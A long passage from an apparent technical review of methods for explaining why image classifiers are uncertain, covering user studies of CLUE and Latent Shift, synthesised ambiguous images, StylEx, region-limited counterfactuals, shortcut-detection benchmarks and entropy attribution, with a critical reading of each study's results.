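In the main user study of CLUE, Antorán and colleagues tested the first question with tabular data instead of images, using the law school and reoffending datasets. In each question, participants saw one record labelled "certain" and one labelled "uncertain", and had to say whether the model would be certain about a third. In one example, the uncertain record described a young white man with one prior conviction who had reoffended before. The certain record described a young Black man with no convictions who had not reoffended, and the third record was identical to it except that the man was Hispanic.

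The survey had four versions, which differed only in the source of the certain record. CLUE generated this record in the first version, and local sensitivity, the single-step method, generated it in the second. The third used a real record that a person had picked as similar to the uncertain one, and the fourth used a real record picked at random. Ten graduate students in machine learning took each version and answered 18 questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

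| Source of the certain record | All questions | Model was certain | Model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.22 | 71.00 | 96.25 |
| Picked by a person | 62.22 | 38.00 | 92.50 |
| Picked at random | 61.67 | 31.00 | 100 |
| Local sensitivity | 52.78 | 20.90 | 92.50 |

These percentages imply that the model was certain about ten of the 18 test records and uncertain about eight. Someone who always answered "certain" would have scored 55.6%, higher than the local sensitivity group's score.

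Nearly all of CLUE's advantage came from the records the model was certain about. In a pilot, a participant had matched each test record with a similar uncertain one, so the test records tended to look uncertain. The group with random records answered "uncertain" about 83% of the time, although 44% of the test records were uncertain. The group with CLUE's examples did so 59% of the time, presumably because the examples made it clearer what a certain record looks like.

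Antorán and colleagues calculated p-values below 0.0001 for CLUE's advantage over each alternative. The tests assume that the answers are independent. They note that this may not be true, but consider the p-values low enough to be convincing anyway.

The result may not carry over to images. A person can compare records in the reoffending data line by line because each has seven named features, but an edited digit has no such list, and its slant, thickness and loop may all have changed at once.

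### A smaller study with digits

Antorán and colleagues also describe a small study with images in an appendix. They kept only the 4s, 7s and 9s from MNIST. From the training set, they removed 40 7s with a crossbar and the 12 7s most similar to each, for a total of 520 images. They did the same for 4s with a closed, triangular top. Both kinds of digit stayed in the test set, so the researchers knew why the classifier was unsure about them.

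Ten graduate students predicted whether the classifier would be certain about ten new digits. Five saw only example digits labelled "certain" or "uncertain" and were right 67% of the time. The other five also saw CLUE's altered version of each uncertain example and were right 88% of the time.

This is encouraging, but each figure comes from about 50 answers by five people. The first group also saw no altered images, so the benefit may have come from seeing any cleaner version of the digit rather than from CLUE in particular. A group that saw plain VAE reconstructions would have tested this. Leaving digits out of the training data also gave the classifier two unusually clear weaknesses, which are probably easier to spot than most causes of low confidence.

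User studies of other counterfactual explanations have had mixed results. *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images* (2022) notes that most such studies have used tabular data. In one study it reviews, counterfactuals helped people understand an app's predictions. In another, they did not make people's own predictions more accurate, and people followed the app's advice even when it was wrong. *Improving Model Understanding and Trust with Counterfactual Explanations of Model Confidence* (2022) reports two studies in which explanations of confidence improved understanding and trust. It found no evidence that a visual presentation was easier to understand than examples. More trust helps only if people trust the model more when it is right than when it is wrong.

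### Radiologists and false positives

Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, tested trust directly, with chest X-rays. Their method, Latent Shift, encodes an X-ray and moves its code z along a straight line:

z_λ = z + λ∇f(G(z)),

where f is the classifier's predicted probability of a finding, such as an enlarged heart, and λ sets how far the code moves. Negative values of λ remove the features that support the finding. The program joins the decoded images into a short looping video.

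The objective is the probability of the finding, not entropy, which would at first rise if the probability fell from 0.6 to 0.3.

Two radiologists, with 2 and 12 years of experience, judged 240 X-rays in which the classifier had detected one of six findings. Half of these detections were false positives. The radiologists saw each X-ray twice, once with three conventional heat maps and once with the Latent Shift video and its own heat map. Each time, they rated their confidence in the classifier's prediction from 1 to 5.

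With the video, the observers' average confidence rose by 0.15 points for correct predictions (p = 0.01) and by 0.04 points for false positives (p = 0.57). Ideally, confidence in the false positives would have fallen. Cohen and colleagues say that the results raise concerns about overconfidence, although some of the reference labels may have been wrong.

The important question for patients is whether the videos helped the radiologists tell correct predictions from false ones. The gap between the ratings for correct and false predictions widened by only 0.11 points. If the ratings were independent, their spread implies a standard error of about 0.09 for that figure, so chance could easily explain it.

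A short report on the same experiment, *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), gives results for individual findings. For masses, confidence rose by 0.25 for correct predictions and fell by 0.15 for false ones. For atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, it rose by 0.23 and fell by 0.03. These were the best two of six findings, with only 40 ratings of each kind, so they may be partly luck. One explanation for the result on masses is that the classifier sometimes mistook a port, a device implanted under the skin, for a mass, and the video showed the port shrinking as the predicted probability fell.

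One radiologist also suspected that the classifier detected pneumothorax (air around the lung) from the chest tube used to treat it. The videos can therefore help readers form hypotheses about a classifier even if they do not make them better at catching its errors.

The videos also leave out any features that the autoencoder removes, because it generates every frame. Merely passing an X-ray through the autoencoder lowered the predicted probability of a finding by an average of 0.12 when the finding was present and 0.04 when it was absent.

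### Do people disagree where classifiers are unsure?

For ordinary photographs, a classifier's uncertainty predicts human disagreement poorly. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) compares the two on CIFAR-10H and FER+, image collections in which many people labelled each image, and reports weak to moderate correlations. All the models in a group gave the same label to 93% of the images on which people agreed, but also to 78% of those on which people disagreed.

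Ordinary datasets contain few ambiguous images, however, so researchers have started to generate them. The largest such experiment comes from Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They trained a diffusion model on MNIST and used a classifier to guide it. At each step, the program removes some noise and then adjusts the image to lower a loss ℓ:

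xₜ₋₁ = D(xₜ) − γ∇ℓ(xₜ),

where D is one denoising step and γ is the strength of the guidance. The process starts from noise, so the resulting digits are not edits of one real image, and there is no original to compare them with. Wei and colleagues also describe a version with a penalty on distance from a randomly chosen MNIST digit, which is closer to a search around a real image.

The paper describes two ways to make a classifier unsure. One maximises entropy, which peaks at 2.30 nats when each of the ten digits has a probability of 0.1. This objective could reward a shape that resembles no digit. The other minimises cross-entropy to an even split between two chosen digits, such as 3 and 7, so its target is an image that the classifier finds ambiguous between those two. The entropy of that split is 0.69 nats.

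The paper is inconsistent about which objective produced the images shown to people. One passage in the appendix says maximum entropy. The two-digit objective seems more likely, because the filter for these images required the two highest probabilities to exceed 0.4 and the scoring of people's answers depended on two target digits.

Half of the images came from a different objective, which required two classifiers to assign the same image to different digits, each with over 90% confidence.

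To keep the images recognisable, Wei and colleagues first asked people whether previously generated images were digits. They then trained a network to predict people's answers and used it to guide and filter the final images, so the remaining ambiguity was mostly about which digit an image showed.

In the main experiment, 400 people each identified 500 images, choosing from the ten digits. Wei and colleagues excluded 154 people who made too many mistakes on ordinary digits mixed in as checks. The remaining 246 people gave 116,715 answers about 19,943 images, a dataset called variMNIST.

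Wei and colleagues counted an image as a success if at least 80% of the answers were one of the two target digits and each target received at least 10%. If one target received less than 10%, they called the result biased. Successes and biased results together made up nearly 80% of the images, but in a biased result people mostly agreed on one digit. Human entropy, calculated from the shares of people who chose each digit, was close to zero for about half of the images. People thus often agreed on images that made the classifiers uncertain or made them disagree.

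The success rate also depended heavily on the pair of digits. It exceeded 35% for 1 and 7, 1 and 2, and 4 and 9, but was below 3% for 1 and 8, 2 and 9, and 7 and 8. People disagreed more often about images on which two classifiers disagreed than about images on which one classifier was unsure.

Each image had only about six answers, so these measurements are coarse. If five people choose 4 and one chooses 9, the human entropy is 0.45 nats and the image can count as a success, even if the person who chose 9 pressed the wrong key. Conversely, if 10% of all people would see a 9, six people will still all agree about half the time.

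### What correlations of 0.08 and 0.74 mean

Wei and colleagues compared human entropy with the entropy of several classifiers. For VGG, a convolutional network, the rank correlation was 0.08 before they trained VGG on human answers and 0.74 afterwards. A rank correlation of 1 means that the classifier and people order the images identically by ambiguity, and 0 means that the two orders have no consistent relation.

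The figure of 0.08 is for the classifier as it would normally be used. VGG's entropy on these images barely predicts which ones people will disagree on more. An image on which an ordinary classifier has high entropy may therefore look clear to people.

How Wei and colleagues chose the images may have lowered this correlation. VGG helped to produce about 30% of them. Their filter kept VGG's entropy between 0.67 and 1.47 nats for images meant to make it uncertain, and below 0.55 nats for images meant to make it confidently predict a different digit from another classifier. The filter applied these limits regardless of what people saw in the images. The correlation could be higher on an ordinary mixture of clear and unclear digits.

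The figure of 0.74 is for a different classifier, trained on human answers to images of the same kind. It shows that the images contain enough information to predict much of the human disagreement, and that VGG can learn to use it. It does not show that the original VGG and people were unsure for the same reasons. Lowering the retrained classifier's entropy might well produce digits that people find clearer, but those digits would not explain the original classifier's uncertainty.

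Wei and colleagues then trained a separate classifier for each participant, which predicted that person's answers about five percentage points better than the shared classifier did. In a follow-up with 18 people, they generated images on which two participants' classifiers disagreed and showed them to those two participants. When the pair chose different target digits, each person picked the intended one about 12 percentage points more often than with the earlier images. But the share of images on which the pair disagreed rose by only three points, so the method was better at predicting who would choose which digit than at causing disagreement.

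### Ambiguous facial expressions from real photographs

In *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs for Uncovering Human Perceptual Variability*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from real photographs of faces in RAF-DB, a collection labelled with six emotions. They converted each photograph into an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises its content. A diffusion model added noise to the embedding and then removed the noise, while a classifier guided the result towards two chosen emotions, such as anger and fear. A second diffusion model turned the new embedding into a picture.

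The objective was again not entropy. The paper gives the loss as −p × q, where p is the classifier's prediction and q the target distribution. If this means a sum over the emotions, with equal targets for anger and fear, the loss is

−0.5(p_anger + p_fear).

The loss is −0.5 both for an even split between the two target emotions and for complete certainty about anger. It therefore rules out the other four emotions without favouring ambiguity between the two targets. To select for ambiguity, Deng and colleagues kept an image only if the classifier's activation for each target emotion was higher than it was for 75% of the photographs in RAF-DB.

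Participants saw each face for a fifth of a second and chose one of the six emotions. Deng and colleagues excluded 34 of the 100 participants for errors on check images, which left 22,450 answers about 1,678 images, or about 13 per image. Participants disagreed at least somewhat about the vast majority of the faces. But they might also disagree about many unaltered faces after such a brief look, so this alone does not show that the guidance made the faces more ambiguous.

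The correlation between human entropy and the entropy of a classifier called DAN rose from 0.26 to 0.85 after DAN was trained on human answers. Both values are higher than those for VGG and digits. One possible reason is that 13 answers per image measure human disagreement more precisely than six.

The real photograph only loosely influences the final picture, because the second diffusion model is not guided by the classifier and adds a lot of random variation. Participants also judged single generated faces rather than a photograph and its altered version. The experiment therefore cannot show which change to a given face made people less sure of its expression. To test that, researchers could show one group the reconstruction of a photograph, another group a lower-entropy version and a third group a higher-entropy version, then compare how much the people within each group disagree.

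### Images between a duck and a rabbit

Researchers can also make ambiguous images without any classifier, which avoids building one classifier's weaknesses into the test. Hu, DuTell and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Human–Machine Perceptual Alignment with Semantically Ambiguous Images*, mixed the text embeddings of "a duck" and "a rabbit":

e(α) = (1 − α)e_duck + αe_rabbit.

They gave the mixture to Stable Diffusion and generated 300 pictures with α between 0.3 and 0.7. They also varied the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the text influences the picture.

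Nineteen people saw each picture for half a second and chose "duck" or "rabbit". Hu and colleagues then fitted an S-shaped curve to the share of "rabbit" answers as α increased. The curve gives the value of α at which the answers split evenly and how steeply the share changes there. They did the same for eight ImageNet classifiers, using simulated answers drawn from each classifier's probabilities for rabbits and ducks.

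At a guidance scale of 7.5, people split evenly between "duck" and "rabbit" at α = 0.48. The classifiers did so between 0.40 and 0.46, so they switched to "rabbit" while the text was still weighted towards "duck". Their curves were also steeper, with slopes between 7.1 and 8.5, compared with 6.4 for people.

Even this modest shift changes which pictures are ambiguous. ResNet-50 was evenly split at α = 0.42, with a slope of 7.9. According to its fitted curve, it would choose "rabbit" about 87% of the time at α = 0.48, where people are evenly divided. A search for pictures on which ResNet-50 is least confident would tend to find ones that people more often call ducks.

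The classifiers were generally accurate on generated animals. On 120 pictures from unmixed prompts, seven of the eight classifiers made no mistakes and the other, AlexNet, made one. A second experiment used elephants and rabbits and tested 20 different people. The classifiers were again mostly further from the midpoint than people were, but by a smaller margin. The size of the mismatch therefore depends on the pair of concepts.

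These measurements ignore every ImageNet class except ducks and rabbits. Hu and colleagues averaged each classifier's probabilities separately over two kinds of duck and three kinds of rabbit, then rescaled the two averages to sum to one. If a classifier gave ducks and rabbits an average probability of 0.01 each and assigned almost all the remaining probability to a teapot, it would count as evenly split between duck and rabbit, even though its prediction entropy would be low.

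### Images on which robust classifiers disagree

Adversarial training might be expected to bring a classifier's judgements closer to people's, since it reduces sensitivity to changes that people can't see. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with four adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers. An evolutionary search adjusted the inputs of BigGAN, a generator of photographs, to minimise

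−ln f₁(A) − ln f₂(B),

where f₁(A) is the first classifier's probability for one class and f₂(B) is the second classifier's probability for another. The objective is disagreement between the two classifiers, not the entropy of either. At its minimum, neither classifier is unsure on its own, so all the uncertainty of the pair is epistemic.

The researchers generated 1,008 images from eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people took part, and ten judged each image, choosing between its two target classes and rating their own certainty. A participant's answer matched the majority view of the other nine about 85% to 87% of the time, but matched the four classifiers' answers only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than guessing.

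Part of this result follows from the design. The two classifiers always give opposite answers, so a person who agrees with one must disagree with the other, and the average over all four classifiers has to be 50%. Individual classifiers could still have scored far from 50%. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people who judged images as one of the classifiers did, that classifier scored between 85.5% and 87.9%. In the real experiment, no classifier scored much higher or lower than the others.

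Classifiers that had not been used to generate an image agreed with people about it more often than the classifier that had. The original four matched people's answers 64.6% to 72.0% of the time on images made with the other classifiers. Another 17 robust classifiers averaged 67.3%, compared with 81.3% agreement between pairs of people. Some of the mismatch is therefore specific to the classifier that the search targeted, and some is common to robust classifiers. Among the 17, there was no sign that more robust classifiers agreed better with people.

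Wei and colleagues found that disagreement between classifiers was the better way to make people disagree about digits, whereas people here largely agreed. The choice of classes may explain the difference, because it is easy to draw a shape between a 4 and a 9 but there is no natural halfway point between a lion and a container ship.

Having only two labels to choose from could also have made people look more consistent than they were, since someone who sees an unidentifiable metallic shape can still prefer "race car" to "lion". The certainty ratings suggest that this is not the main explanation. When participants said they were certain, their answers matched the majority of the other participants about 93% of the time, but still matched the targeted classifiers only 48.0% to 52.6% of the time.

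## Checking whether a changed feature is one the classifier uses

Suppose a classifier is unsure whether a person in a photograph is smiling. A search returns a similar face with lower entropy, and someone who compares the two images notices that the mouth is wider. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier judges smiles by the mouth. That conclusion takes four steps:

1. The search changed several features of the image.
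2. The classifier's entropy fell.
3. A viewer named one of the changed features.
4. Therefore, the classifier relies on that feature.

The classifier's output confirms that entropy fell, provided that the reconstruction is the baseline. The conclusion in step 4 can still be wrong. Another change may have lowered the entropy, a different edit might have worked equally well, or the viewer may have noticed only what they expected to see.

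### How the inference can fail

*Rethinking Visual Counterfactual Explanations Through Region Constraint* (Sobieski, Grzywaczewski and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of features that change together. An existing method edited a photograph of a jay until the classifier labelled it a bulbul, another songbird. The edit altered the bird's head and feathers, but also the texture of the branch and the copyright caption. Any of these changes, or a combination of them, could have caused the new label.

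A photograph can also have several equally good edits. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a classifier that changed its answer from "blond" to "not blond" when the search darkened the person's hair, and also when it added a beard. Goldwasser and Hooker call this the Rashomon effect, where one outcome can have several valid explanations that conflict. A search that returned only the darker hair would not reveal that the classifier also relies on beards.

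The same problem affects explanations of low confidence. In the earlier example of a dog in shadow and partly behind a fence, either brightening the dog or removing the fence might alone make the classifier confident, so neither the shadow nor the fence would be the sole cause. Methods that search for diverse edits can find both, but they don't establish how much the shadow and the fence each contributed to the low confidence.

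Sobieski and colleagues also warn of confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) shows two edits intended to turn "not smiling" into "smiling". One changes the mouth so that the person really smiles. The other leaves the mouth alone and makes a watermark more opaque, which a viewer who looked only at the mouth would miss. The paper calls the second edit a false counterfactual because the person still isn't smiling. But this edit is more useful for finding a fault, since it suggests that the classifier has learned a shortcut, a feature that predicted the label in training but has nothing to do with smiling.

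Researchers can reduce this bias by asking viewers to list every difference between two images before telling them which has the lower entropy. They should also include control pairs, in which the images differ but have nearly equal entropy. If viewers explain the control pairs as readily as the real ones, their explanations of the real ones deserve little weight.

### An example with brightness and shape

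In an invented example, a classifier has two classes, "square" and "circle". A photograph shows a dim square with rounded corners, and the classifier gives "square" a probability of 0.60. In the generator's training images, squares were usually bright and circles were usually dark. The search therefore sharpens the corners and brightens the object in the same edit, which lowers the entropy from 0.67 to 0.19 nats.

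Four different classifiers could produce this result. The table shows their entropies in nats when the two changes are also made separately.

| What the classifier uses | No edit | Both changes | Brightness only | Shape only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.67 |
| Shape | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.19 |
| Both, added together | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Only the combination | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

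The search supplies only the first two columns of numbers, which are the same for all four classifiers. Repeating it from slightly different codes would not tell them apart if the generator always changed brightness and shape together. The separate edits distinguish all four classifiers.

A researcher can brighten the object with ordinary image software instead of a generator. Sharpening the corners while keeping the object dim is harder, because the generator's training data contained few dim squares. The classifier's training data may have contained few as well, so its response could reflect the unusual combination as well as the shape. Editing the features separately is therefore most reliable when they also vary independently in at least some real images.

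### Changing one attribute at a time

*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduced StylEx, which automatically finds edits that change a single attribute. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN with an internal layer of "style" coordinates, many of which control one visible attribute, such as the size of an animal's pupils. An ordinary GAN may fail to reproduce the details a classifier uses, so StylEx includes the classifier in the GAN's training. The generator receives the classifier's output as an extra input, and a loss term penalises reconstructions that the classifier scores differently from the original.

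After training, a procedure called AttFind selects the attributes:

1. Change each style coordinate, in both directions, on many images.
2. Average the resulting change in the target class's logit.
3. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average effect.
4. Set aside the images on which this edit had a large effect, and repeat with the rest.

Lang and colleagues use a class logit as the objective instead of entropy. They counted how many of 1,000 images changed class after edits to at most ten attributes. They also showed viewers two animations of one attribute and asked which of two further animations showed the same attribute, so a viewer who guessed would be right 50% of the time.

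| Classifier | Class changed, ordinary GAN | Class changed, StylEx | Viewers correct, StylEx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% | 96.0% |
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% | 98.3% |
| Cats or dogs | 15.7% | 25.0% | 93.3% |
| Wild cat species | 18.9% | 66.7% | – |
| Sick or healthy leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% | 91.6% |
| Retinal disease | 0% | 100% | – |

Including the classifier in training made little difference for faces but was essential for the retinal images, where the ordinary GAN produced only healthy eyes. Cats and dogs differ in so many ways that changing ten attributes was rarely enough to change the class. Changing 40 changed it for 94% of the images.

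Other viewers described the most prominent change in one to four words. For the top attribute of the age classifier, everyone used the word "glasses". This is good evidence that the attribute is recognisable, but weaker evidence that it is isolated. A coordinate that adds glasses might also deepen wrinkles around the eyes, and viewers asked to name only the most prominent change would not mention the wrinkles.

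AttFind would need one change to study entropy. It discards any coordinate that, on average, raises the target logit both when increased and when decreased, because such an effect is inconsistent. But for a digit halfway between a 4 and a 9, opening or closing the loop should lower the entropy, so the equivalent rule for entropy would discard the feature that makes the digit ambiguous.

### Confining the edit to a region

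Sobieski and colleagues change only a chosen region of the image. Their method masks the region and fills it in with a generative model, which the classifier guides towards a new class. For the jay, they made one edit to the head and a separate edit to the body, and the classifier labelled both results "bulbul".

The region can be drawn by hand or selected automatically. The automatic version divides the image into small squares, adds up a standard measure of how much the pixels in each square influenced the prediction, and keeps the highest-scoring squares. In the table, the edits cover 10% of the image, and the comparison is with the earlier method that had the best (lowest) FID.

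| Classes exchanged | Label changed, region method | FID | Label changed, earlier method | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra and sorrel horse | 94.7% | 8.0 | 57.8% | 33.1 |
| Cheetah and cougar | 100% | 17.2 | 99.0% | 46.9 |
| Egyptian and Persian cat | 100% | 23.0 | 98.5% | 46.6 |

Part of the FID improvement comes from the design, because an image with 90% of its area unchanged is bound to resemble real photographs.

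Sobieski and colleagues argue that these edits show with certainty that the new prediction depends on the changed region. This is true of the region as a whole, but the beak, colour and texture of the head may all have changed together, so the edit doesn't show which of them affected the prediction. In the earlier example, brightness and shape occupy the same pixels, so restricting the edit to a region could not separate them. The filled-in region might also contain subtle patterns that exploit the classifier's weaknesses.

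A useful control is to repeat the search in an unrelated region of the same size. If changing a patch of sky lowers the entropy as much as changing the bird's head, the head edit is little evidence that the classifier uses the head. An entropy search also needs regions chosen for their effect on entropy, because the pixels that most support "jay" may not be the ones that make the classifier unsure.

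### Importance scores for an edited image

Goldwasser and Hooker measure which named attributes changed during a latent search. They use the face photographs in CelebA, which come with 40 labels, such as "eyeglasses" and "wearing lipstick". A separate model gₐ predicts each attribute a, and the importance score for an edit from image x to image x′ is

φₐ = (gₐ(x′) − gₐ(x)) / range of a.

For a yes-or-no attribute, the range is 1, so if the predicted probability of lipstick falls from 0.90 to 0.20, lipstick scores −0.70. The attribute models were logistic regressions that Goldwasser and Hooker trained on the latent codes of 10,000 photographs, which takes much less computation than training a neural network for each attribute. To summarise a classifier's behaviour, they averaged the scores over 100 edited images, reversing the sign when the search had lowered the classifier's output. Makeup,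 lipstick and arched eyebrows were among the highest-scoring attributes for the classifier of youth.

These scores make a viewer less likely to overlook a change, but they cover only labelled attributes. In one example, the search shortened the person's hair, and no score recorded this because CelebA has no label for hair length. The nearest label was wavy hair.

A more serious limitation is that the score measures how much an attribute changed, not how much the classifier responded to it. If the generator always adds lipstick when it makes a face younger, lipstick will score highly even if the classifier ignores it. Averaging over more images will not correct this, because the same link affects all of them. The scores also compare only the first and last images of the search. Checking the intermediate images would still not separate lipstick from the other changes, even if lipstick and confidence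 rose together at every step.

Goldwasser and Hooker suggest restricting each step of the search to directions in the latent space that correspond to labelled attributes, so that those attributes could account for the whole edit. A researcher could then undo the changes in the final image one attribute at a time. For example, if the search added lipstick and removing it leaves the entropy unchanged, the lipstick was a side effect of the search.

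### Tests with planted shortcuts

Bender and colleagues tested whether image searches reveal shortcuts that they had deliberately taught to classifiers. In one dataset of face photographs, a copyright tag in the corner was correlated with smiling. In another, called Square, the correct label depended on the brightness of a small square, but the background's brightness was correlated with the label, and the classifier learned to use the background. In a third, all the malignant tissue samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another.

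The paper that introduced the Smooth Counterfactual Explorer (SCE) compared it with three existing diffusion-based methods, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. All four search for a change of class, not a change in entropy. SCE trains a copy of the classifier with smoother gradients and uses that copy for the search. It leaves parts of the photograph unchanged where no change is needed, and it blocks changes already used in earlier results for the same photograph, so that the next result has to rely on a different change.

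The main test measured whether the results could help repair the classifier. A simulated user, who knew the true features, used the edited images to correct the training data, and the researchers then retrained the classifier. The gain is the share of errors that retraining removed, measured on test images without the planted correlation. For example, a rise in accuracy from 80% to 95% removes 15 of every 20 errors, a gain of 75%. A negative gain means errors increased.

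| Planted shortcut | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright tag, ResNet | 37.8% | 3.0% | 8.3% | 69.6% |
| Copyright tag, Vision Transformer | 16.0% | −0.4% | 0.2% | 30.9% |
| Background brightness | 0.0% | 9.3% | −3.3% | 93.4% |
| Hospital | 7.0% | −3.8% | 16.3% | 22.0% |

The Square results show that a small, realistic edit can mislead people about which features a classifier uses. Bender and colleagues compared how often the edits changed the background with how often they should have, given the classifier's reliance on it. The ratio was 104% for SCE, 37% for ACE, 7% for FastDiME and 0% for DiME, so a person looking at DiME's images would have had no reason to suspect that the classifier used the background. The existing methods changed the label only 3% to 32% of the time, compared with 100% for SCE.

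On this dataset, SCE depended most on the smoothed classifier. Without it, the search changed the label only 2% of the time and the gain fell to zero. Without the diffusion model that keeps images realistic, the gain was 32.8%. Blocking repeated changes mattered less, since the gain was still 89.9% without it.

Another test checked whether an edit also changed the label given by a new copy of the classifier, trained from different starting weights to imitate the original. On the copyright-tag images, 100% of SCE's successful edits for the ResNet also changed the copy's label, compared with 56% for ACE and 12% for DiME. This test may favour SCE, because SCE also uses an imitation of the classifier in its search.

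The simulated user also recognised every relevant change, which a real person might not. The gains therefore measure how much useful information the images contain, not how much of it people would notice. In *SCE-LITE-HQ* (2026), Zeid and Bender report that their successor to SCE matches or exceeds earlier methods on natural and medical images, with much less computation.

An entropy search could use the same datasets. A smiling face without the usual copyright tag gives the classifier conflicting evidence, so the prediction entropy may be high. A good method should find that adding the tag lowers the entropy, even though a person would examine the mouth first.

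### Attributing entropy to pixels

Attribution methods offer a different kind of evidence by dividing a number, such as the entropy, among the pixels of the existing image rather than producing a new one. Perez, Skalski and colleagues (2021) do this in *Attribution of Predictive Uncertainties in Classification Models* by following a path from a confident image to the uncertain photograph.

They first use a VAE to find a nearby image x⁰ that the classifier puts in the same class as the photograph x, with almost no entropy. This is similar to CLUE, except that the class has to stay the same. A second search finds the code that best reproduces the photograph. The method then moves in a straight line between the two codes, decodes the images along the way, and adds a short final step from the reconstruction to the photograph. Pixel i receives the score

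Aᵢ = ∫ (∂H/∂xᵢ) dxᵢ,

which adds up the effect of that pixel's changes on the entropy along the path. The scores for all pixels sum to H(x) − H(x⁰), or approximately the photograph's entire entropy. This property is called completeness.

Completeness guarantees that the features' shares add up to the total change in entropy, but it doesn't fix the size of each share. Suppose that closing a digit's loop and thickening its stroke together lower the entropy by 0.7 nats, but neither has any effect alone. If the loop closes first along the path, the thickening gets credit for all 0.7 nats. If the stroke thickens first, the loop gets all the credit. If both change at the same rate and the effect is proportional to their product, each gets 0.35 nats. The shares add up to 0.7 nats in all three cases, and the VAE determines which split the method gives.

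To compare methods, Perez and colleagues blurred the pixels to which each method attributed the most uncertainty. The table shows how much of the entropy this removed when the blurring affected about 5% of the image's information content.

| Method | Digits | Smiles | Bags under eyes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path through the VAE | 87% | 32% | 17% |
| Straight pixel path from a confident image | 87% | 18% | 15% |
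| Straight pixel path from a plain image | 51% | 8% | 12% |
| CLUE's pixel differences | 29% | 3% | 1% |

The path through the VAE had a clear advantage on smiles but not on digits. CLUE's poor scores apply to its difference map, not its altered image. The size of a pixel's change is a poor measure of its importance, because a pixel can change a lot without affecting the entropy much. Blurring is also an imperfect test, because the cause of low confidence may be a missing feature, such as the top of a loop, which blurring cannot add.

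If CLUE and the method of Perez and colleagues both highlight a digit's loop, their agreement is weaker evidence that the classifier uses the loop when both methods share a VAE. Both begin by searching the VAE's latent space for a confident image. If the VAE always thickens the stroke when it closes the loop, the thickening will appear in both results. Using a different generator for each method would help, although two generators trained on the same images may have learned the same link between closed loops and thicker strokes.

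### Why features can share responsibility for uncertainty

Bley, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty by Exposing Second-Order Effects*, avoid generators altogether, and they point out that CLUE's need for one exposes its explanations to the generator's biases. They explain the variance of an ensemble's outputs rather than softmax entropy. Their method first divides each network's output among the input features, using an existing attribution technique. It then computes the covariance of these contributions across the networks:

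Rᵢⱼ = Covₘ(cₘᵢ, cₘⱼ),

where cₘᵢ is the contribution of feature i to the output of network m. The entries Rᵢᵢ measure how much the networks disagree about one feature, and the other entries measure how their disagreements about two features combine. If the contributions add up to each network's output, the entries of R add up to the variance.

Suppose an ensemble has two networks and a photograph shows a person with a hat and glasses. The hat and the glasses each add 1 to the output in one network and subtract 1 in the other. The outputs are 2 and −2, so the variance is 4, of which 1 comes from the hat, 1 from the glasses and 2 from their effects varying together. Removing the hat leaves outputs of 1 and −1 and a variance of 1, which removes three-quarters of the uncertainty. Removing only the glasses has the same effect, so two separate searches could each appear to have found the main cause.

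The interaction can also hide uncertainty. If one network adds 1 for the hat and subtracts 1 for the glasses, and the other does the reverse, both output zero and the variance is zero. Removing the hat raises the variance to 1, even though it removes one of the two features the networks disagreed about.

Bley and colleagues conclude that such second-order effects (single-feature variances and interactions) dominate predictive uncertainty. They tested this on seven tabular datasets by removing features in order of importance and measuring how quickly the variance fell, where lower scores are better. Their best version used only the single-feature variances and scored 0.269 on average. Including the interactions raised the score to 0.284. The same attribution technique without the covariance step scored 0.288, and a method based on the gradient of the variance scored 0.482. They suggest that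 interactions are hard to assign to individual features and become unreliable as the input moves away from the original.

They also tested the method on photographs of faces, using networks whose uncertainty had a known cause. They trained five networks to classify faces as male or female without any training photographs of people wearing eyeglasses, and repeated the experiment with hats. They then trained copies of the networks further on the missing photographs. For the 100 test images whose uncertainty fell most, the method attributed much of the uncertainty to the glasses or hats before the further training, and much less after it. This selection makes the result clearer than it would be for typical photographs, but the result does show that the method can find a known gap in the training data without a generator.

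If this method and an entropy search both identified the glasses, their agreement would be more informative than agreement between two methods that use the same VAE. It still would not be an exact confirmation, because an ensemble's output variance and a single classifier's entropy can have different causes.

### Whether uncertainty is a sound basis for explanation

Sokol and colleagues argue that uncertainty can provide a principled basis for counterfactual explanations. They require an altered example to be realistic and clearly in its new class. They derive both requirements from epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty, which the search described earlier lowers in turn, instead of using separate measures to check them.

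The experiments used nine tabular datasets and ensembles of 20 networks, and compared the method with four existing ones, including CLUE. Searching with uncertainty alone produced examples that were clearly in the desired class, but it did poorly on similarity to the original and on consistency between neighbouring cases. It also scored badly for realism, although the realism measure depends on distance. Adding a distance penalty largely corrected these weaknesses and made the method competitive with the alternatives. CLUE found no counterfactuals on some datasets. The results support combining uncertainty with distance, as CLUE's loss does, but the experiments measured the quality of the altered examples and did not test whether the model uses the changed features.

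Sokol and colleagues also note that uncertainty depends on the type of model. A linear classifier becomes more certain as a point moves away from its decision boundary, even where there is no training data. A more flexible classifier trained on the same data may be uncertain there. An explanation of low confidence therefore applies to one model and its assumptions, and two accurate models may need different explanations for the same photograph.

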